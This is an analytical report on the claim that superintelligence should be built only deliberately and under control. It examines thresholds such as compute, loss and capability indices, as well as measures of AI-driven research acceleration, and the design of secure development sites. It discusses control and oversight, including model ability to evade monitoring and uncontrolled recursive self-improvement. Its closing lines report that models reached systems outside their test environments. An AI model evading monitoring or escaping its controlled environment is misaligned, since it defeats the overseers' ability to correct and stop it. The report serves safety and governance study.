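# Whether superintelligence should be built only deliberately, under controlled conditions, by informed and thoughtful people

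## What the claim says and where it comes from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who study the subject disagree about whether anyone should and, if so, how. One answer, called "the claim" in this report, is that superintelligence should be built only deliberately, under controlled conditions, by informed and thoughtful people. Readers disagree about whether the claim permits building superintelligence or forbids it, and its conditions are hard to define precisely, even though it can sound like a truism.

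### Superintelligence, and how developers make AI models

Definitions of superintelligence vary, which matters to anyone writing a rule about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal against a rush to build such systems, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would cover systems considerably closer to today's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that some experts set the bar higher and mean AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold and usually means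 AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform.

A frontier developer, meaning a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time, makes a model in two main stages. A model is essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Developers call the remaining error the pretraining loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

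A developer chooses the data, the tasks and the amount of computing used to train a model, but doesn't program its abilities line by line. The developer learns much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described modern AI as "grown more than designed" in a September 2026 essay, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

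Recursive self-improvement is the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, with little human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the full form as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote, adding that the outcome is not inevitable. Some developers use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for full autonomy, as Associated Press reporters explained in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Self-improvement in the loose sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The strict sense is the relevant one for the claim, because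 a system that builds its own successor might create superintelligence without any person having decided to do so.

### Four conditions and the word "only"

The four conditions describe a single project. It is deliberate if people knowingly decide to build superintelligence, rather than arriving at it through a training run or a chain of self-improvement that goes further than anyone intended. It is controlled if the people in charge can limit what the system does and what it can access, and can stop it. Its builders are informed if they know enough about the system to predict its behavior and have evidence for the prediction besides their own confidence.

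Being informed does not make a team thoughtful. A team can know the dangers in detail and still press on because a rival is a month behind. Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* describes how this condition might fail, with ten young men in a room drinking Red Bull and deciding whether to flip a switch. The essay also questions whether any single company or research group should make such a decision, however careful its members are.

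*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2022)* discusses a comparison that some people use to argue for caution. The fate of chimpanzees is now in human hands, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. The argument is loose, since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The comparison is more useful for how the two cases differ. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people who build AI have some power to steer its development. The condition that superintelligence be built only deliberately amounts to a demand that they use that power.

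The word "only" applies the four conditions to everyone. If one laboratory satisfied them all but a second, working carelessly, also built a superintelligence, the claim's standard would still not be met. Meeting it therefore requires something to restrain everyone else, in addition to a project's own good conduct.

People interpret the claim in at least three ways. Some read it as permission for any project that meets the four conditions to go ahead. The wording doesn't strictly support that reading, because it presents the conditions as necessary but not as sufficient. Someone can accept all four and also require something else, such as public consent.

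Taken most literally, the claim prohibits anyone from building superintelligence until the conditions are met. How strict this prohibition is depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. Someone who believes nobody can ever meet them could endorse the claim and mean a permanent ban.

The remaining reading is a duty to build well. It assumes that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the people most likely to do it properly should be the ones who do. This keeps the four conditions as a standard for how to build it but gives up on "only", since it assumes that careless builders will not stop. It also depends heavily on the forecast that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, which not everyone accepts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* disputes the story of an inevitable race because so far only Washington appears to be promoting that story.

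### From Good's proviso to the 2025 Statement

The claim combines demands that people have made separately for more than sixty years. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the older worry behind them to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. By 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good was describing machines that design better machines.

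Good proposed an early version of the claim's "only" condition in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one, after which science would advance explosively. He guessed this would happen in 1978. Good thought there should sooner or later be just one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. He was relaxed about how this would come about. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one.

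Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage along with Good's next remark, that people seldom make this point outside science fiction. People still quote the sentence, but many writers leave out the condition, as an article on Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening, where Good declared that human survival depends on building the machine early.

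So Good was in a hurry, and his proviso reflects an expectation that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, once they had it. The claim instead requires builders to be informed before they build. Good's order persists in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, in which the company set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment, the problem of making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and society intend.

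The closest early statement of the claim is a 2015 blog post, Sam Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2*. Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, and he wanted governments to regulate its development before it arrived. Under his proposal, regulators would look for groups training such a system, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, development could take place only on airgapped computers (ones with no network connection), self-improving software would need a human to intervene before each new iteration, and outsiders would review parts of the code.

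These proposals fit the first three conditions fairly well. A human step at every iteration keeps the process deliberate, isolation keeps it controlled, and outside review gives the builders information they might not find or want on their own. Altman expected these measures to work against accidental errors and little else, because "humans will always be the weak link". He also wanted the first such system to operate under a rule against harming humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to implement one. He gave special thanks in his acknowledgements to Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

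Eight years later, Altman was building AI himself. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for the leading projects to coordinate, perhaps through a joint government-backed project or an agreed limit on how fast capabilities grow each year. They also proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would have the power to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Smaller projects would be exempt from these measures. They wrote that how to make a superintelligence technically safe was still an open research question. They also wanted strong public oversight but did not yet know how to design it.

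Someone who favours prohibition until the conditions hold could have written most of that, but not the end of the post. There the three argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising. They added that even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. "So we have to get it right," they concluded, which amounts to a duty to build well. They did not say what OpenAI should do if the technical question is still open when the capability arrives.

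The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep it under control. It was released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The requirement for scientific consensus overlaps with the claim's demands for controlled conditions and informed builders, but the claim doesn't require public support. Its conditions concern the builders and where they work.

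In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, places it between two letters from 2023. The first, published in March by the same institute, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The second, a single sentence published in May by the Center for AI Safety, ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but asked for no particular law or action. Altman and Amodei both signed the second letter. The 2025 statement is more prescriptive than that letter, but it leaves developers free to keep making ordinary AI.

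By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The early signatories were an unusual mix that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. They did not all mean the same thing by signing. In the comments that Hardin collected, Bengio explained what science must establish in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said the text was not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

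The conditional form also drew an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said he would have kept quiet about a flat "never". He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would proceed in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had taken the clause for a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered a related complaint about vagueness by pointing out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but regulators would still need the definitions.

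### Who stands where

The leading developers would build superintelligence under certain conditions. OpenAI wants people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Anthropic wants laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). The 2025 Statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until its two conditions are met. Others think that no conditions suffice. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) argues that control is impossible. US congressman Greg Casar also belongs to this group, and his bill would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some reject the framing, including Kelly,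 who called superhuman AI a myth in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017).

Much of this disagreement is about two predictions that Amadori and colleagues distinguish in their survey of expert views. The first is that AI will transform the world so radically that ordinary economics and geopolitics stop applying. People who doubt this worry about jobs, manipulation and concentrated wealth, and see less need for a special rule about superintelligence. The second is that the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. People who agree tend to fear that a rival will build it first, while those who expect operators to lose control worry about anyone building it.

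The question is practical in December 2026 because the leading developers hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and AI does a growing share of the research that leads to the next model. Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision, according to ABC News. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

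## Whether the step to superintelligence can be a deliberate act

Every large training run is deliberate in the ordinary sense that somebody approves the budget, picks the data and starts the job. Building superintelligence only deliberately would also require people to decide, before a particular run or round of self-improvement, whether to risk producing one.

The leading developers say openly that they aim to build superintelligence, but they could still build it before they decide to, for example two years early in a training run that their staff had planned as routine. To avoid that, someone has to define a capability threshold in advance, measurements have to show when a model is close to it, and the people with authority have to decide what to do before a model crosses it.

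### How the line, the measurement and the decision can fail

Developers already draw lines of this kind for some narrower dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use their safety frameworks to name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Testers can estimate how close a model is to that line by giving novices part of the task, with and without the model, and comparing how often they succeed.

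The threshold for superintelligence is much harder to identify. Nobody can fully test whether a system is "better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks", because the list of tasks is endless. Grading the answers also gets harder as the system surpasses the people grading them.

Even with a good definition, the measurements might not be accurate enough. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but if-then commitments like these work only if the tests behind them are accurate. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. One problem is that people discover a model's abilities only after training it, sometimes just by using it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that two recent models already on sale, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were only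 incrementally better than earlier ones but had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

Even when the measurement works, people may still fail to make a decision. In a series of small improvements, there may never be an obvious moment to stop, since each one looks much like the last, which turned out fine. Using AI to do AI research makes this worse. If a model proposes the experiments, runs them and prepares the next training run, people have fewer chances to decide anything and less time for each decision.

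So a great deal depends on whether there is a number that developers can watch. There are four main candidates.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike test scores, it is known to the developer before the run begins, so a limit on compute can force a decision before training starts. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has can also roughly check whether it is keeping to the limit. This is why lawmakers favor the measure (California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model above 10^26 operations) and why some treaty proposals would cap training compute.

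In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, which makes limits on training compute look much less useful. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders who tracked it were relying on inaccurate figures.

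A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of those releases. According to Kaplan, this is because better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. A fixed limit becomes looser each time algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and its developer could build it under the limit without telling anyone. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, which developers treat as a trade secret.

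METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent part of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic. It was confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, and a count of training operations doesn't include that extra computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists this use of longer working time among several changes that roughly coincided with an earlier acceleration in capabilities.

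Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on a company's total compute might well slow its progress. But such a limit would be a poor way to identify which training run is the dangerous one.

### Pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text that the model has not seen. A loss of 0.904, about what GPT-4o scores on OpenAI's own test, means that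 the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its internal record of this number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt it as a common measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. He thinks intelligence comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data and that most other AI techniques are ways of harnessing it, so developers should track the quality of the predictor. He admitted that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

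*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to a record of loss covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. An improvement of 0.01 used to take five and a half months and now takes a little over three weeks. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

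This may have a more ordinary cause than AI beginning to improve itself, although Pachocki does think that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power it already had to spare. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve may not last.

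The same data fit both a one-off catch-up and the start of something self-sustaining, and one company's record on one small test set can't settle which it is. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The ordinary explanation, a backlog of human research, is only mildly reassuring about whether the step can be deliberate, because someone who had planned in 2025 around the old trend would have been just as surprised by that as by self-improving AI.

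Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and several reasons not to rely on loss alone. The chief one is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. He backed this up by setting models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, in figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
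| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Scores rose ten points across the three Claude models, while their loss hardly changed. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If the developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable.

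A limit on loss might also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two of Kaplan's worries. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, which would presumably mean a larger jump once the limit was lifted.

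Developers could also game the loss. It is an average per token, and they choose how to cut text into tokens. If a passage has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 90. If the same passage is cut into 120 shorter tokens, the same total comes to 0.75 per token, though the model has learned nothing. Dividing the total by something fixed, such as the number of characters, would prevent this. The training data are harder to police. OpenAI tests on its own code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something companies tune. More code in training should lower the loss on code whether or not the model improves at anything else. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so people can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels.

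Lorica notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and Kaplan uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has no known relation to particular abilities. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, choosing a loss at which superintelligence becomes likely is guesswork.

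### Combined capability indices

The obvious alternative is to measure what models can do. Individual benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between models, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale. The method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit the models' results. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic uses an adapted version, which is the source of the index scores above. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes on *Epoch AI*. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

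An index captures gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but it combines very different abilities into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's index with 166. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks this down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, at 167. If the danger is a model that can do AI research, the software engineering score probably matters more than the total. A developer could keep a model's overall score under a limit while its software engineering score was well over it.

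Indices also stop distinguishing between systems at the top of the scale. People wrote most of these tests and know the answers, so a system slightly beyond human level would get nearly everything right, and so would one far beyond it. Anthropic is already having this problem. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported, and it lowered its confidence in its conclusions as a result.

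Developers can raise a benchmark score without intending to cheat. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) presents experiments in which models scored higher on a benchmark when their training documents were selected for having similar words to it. A company that wants a good coding model will choose data like this anyway. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found none in an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no external tools. One possible reason is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. So part of what looks like general progress may be progress on the kinds of tasks developers have trained their models to do.

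This could make an index overstate how close superintelligence is. I think understating it is the more worrying error for the claim, because a saturated index stops rising just when someone needs it to show further progress.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The remaining candidate is to measure the research process instead of the AI it produces. If recursive self-improvement is the most likely way for superintelligence to arrive without anyone deciding to build it, it makes sense to measure how much of the research AI is doing and how much this speeds up the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute.

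The simple versions of this measure are not very good. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic itself said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Using standard economic models, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

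Surveys are no more reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI tools made them three times faster, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, but a review by METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

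The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

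METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion is based on Anthropic's index, where METR estimated that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

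However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told it of "signs of life". On this evidence, people were still making the main decisions in model training at Anthropic in October 2026.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, and it will also apply to nearly all good evidence about how fast AI research is going. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety.

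Much of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models, so anyone outside the company would have noticed it late. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The case of Anthropic's own threshold is more troubling. The public version of its August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speed-up above two as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

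METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, saying that the company appeared to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

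This is about as favourable a case as one could ask for, since Anthropic had defined a line in advance, collected data on it, written a report and invited outsiders in. Yet months later people were debating whether it had crossed the line. This was an early warning threshold, which is supposed to come well before the danger, and being unsure whether it has been crossed is much better than being unsure about a catastrophe. But it would be rash to expect a clearer answer at the line where the danger begins, when research will be moving faster.

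### How far a developer could overshoot

A rough calculation gives an idea of the margin required. Suppose developers agree that nobody will go past 170 on Epoch's index until they have demonstrated certain safeguards. (I picked 170 only because it is a little above GPT-6 Astra's 166. Nobody has proposed it.)

For the rate of improvement, take two scores from Epoch AI: 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is 11.5 points in 323 days, or about 13 points a year. For the delay, suppose that three months pass between a model reaching a given level and the company acting on the results, which is a bit quicker than the sixteen weeks above. The overshoot is the rate multiplied by the delay:

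13 points a year × 0.25 years ≈ 3.3 points

If the company waits until the tests show 170, its newest models will be at about 173 by the time it stops. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, are four points apart. To stop at 170, the company would have to act at around 167. The scores are uncertain by a point or two, so 165 would be safer, but GPT-6 Astra is already past that. If the rate of improvement doubles, the overshoot is 6.5 points and the company has to act at about 162.

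The problem with acceleration is clearer in pretraining loss. A three-month delay means an overshoot of 0.0055 at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but 0.039 at the rate since February 2026, more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A developer that set its margin by the earlier trend would have made it seven times too small, and would have found out only after the trend changed.

Even this is generous, because it treats progress as smooth. Models improve in steps, and some are large. On Anthropic's index, o1 is 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. A step of that size could take a developer from well below a threshold to far beyond it with no measurement in between. Testing the model repeatedly during training and running the tests faster would both shorten the delay, but they would do little to catch abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

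An overshoot may not matter much if the company can discover it, shelve the model and return to the decision it should have made earlier. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models gives some support to this view. But the model must also do nothing important before it is shelved, and companies do not leave new models idle. By August, Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively in its own research and engineering, so a model past the line could have spent months helping to build the next one.

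### Proposals for shared limits

Pachocki proposed using measurements like these to make decisions. Developers would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a follow-up post that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November. The post proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before continuing, and the limits would move as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew.

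The argument for shared limits is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI had experienced this when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Under a shared rule, each company would at least know what the others were required to do.

This is close to what the claim requires, because somebody would have to make a decision at each limit, and the default would be to stop. OpenAI wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't named the first limit or the evidence that would pass the check. These are separate problems, since a score can determine when a model needs close review without determining what the reviewer should find. The proposal would also need to specify who reviews the evidence (in effect, a safety case) and who can order a company to stop.

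Kaplan agreed with the aim and wanted a broader set of measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Several measures are harder to game than one, as in the o3 example, where a limit on loss would have missed the model but a limit on the index would have caught it. But more measures also create more room to argue about whether a model has crossed a line when it exceeds one limit and not another. Companies under competitive pressure will be inclined to believe the measure that lets them continue, so the agreement would have to state in advance that exceeding any single limit is enough to trigger a stop.

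Kaplan also said that he most wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Requiring that oversight may be a better place to draw a line than any benchmark score, because developers discover a model's abilities after the fact, whereas they choose whether their AI systems may start a major training run without a person's approval. A company can make a rule about that today, much as Altman suggested in 2015, and the rule will not become obsolete when the benchmarks saturate. Its weakness is that approval can turn into a formality. If AI agents design the run, carry out the preliminary experiments and write the summary that the approver reads, a person may sign off on each step with little idea what the next model will be able to do.

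## What a controlled development site consists of

A developer that overshoots a limit will have a stronger model than it planned, perhaps for months. The harm the model can do in that time depends largely on where it runs and who is in charge of it. Anyone planning a controlled site should therefore design it for a more capable model than they expect to train.

A controlled development site has five parts. Isolation separates the model from outside networks, above all the internet, so that an error or a hostile act stays within the site. Security stops outsiders and dishonest employees from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Observation means recording what the model does and checking the record for signs of trouble. Authority to halt means that particular people can stop a run at once, even if that wastes a week of expensive computing. Staged release means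 that a model moves from research to staff use, and then to public release, only after a review at each step.

A gap in one part can make the others useless. If nobody has the power to halt a run, observers can do little more than record an accident. If isolation has failed, a halt can come too late, because stopping a run inside the site doesn't recall anything that has already left it. Someone who steals the model can run it without any of the site's precautions.

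### Protection against theft

The usual scale for security against theft comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five levels by the attackers a site should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the site should be able to stop |
|---|---|
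| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers using untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

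Each level includes the measures of those below it. At level 2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At level 3 employees can use the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, so a thief would need a long time to extract a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes. At level 5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security, except when a production system needs them, and nobody enters unsupervised.

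In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies, which is one argument for a government-run site. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority. Some also wanted to limit the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

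Developers do not publish their level, but Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate in *Security*, a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025). She helps lead a task force of about 40 people that wants US developers to have the option of level 5 within three years. She thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3, a few might have started on level 4, and some were much further behind.

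The leaders have probably improved since then, but none is likely to have reached level 5. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In October the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk. So the best-protected superintelligence project today might withstand a criminal gang, but its managers could not count on it withstanding a determined foreign state.

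Even perfect protection of the weights would leave the research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this kind of knowledge, which employees remember and can reveal in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways of stealing it. A thief who has the methods still needs chips and data, but can then build a comparable model somewhere with no controls.

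RAND's scale also grades only defences against people who want to steal the model, but a site that holds a very capable model must guard against the model's own conduct as well. Thiergart suggests treating such a model as a new type of insider threat, meaning an employee with legitimate access whose intentions are uncertain.

### OpenAI's three stages

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that models had reached systems outside their test environments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that one case, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, led the company to pause some of its frontier training.

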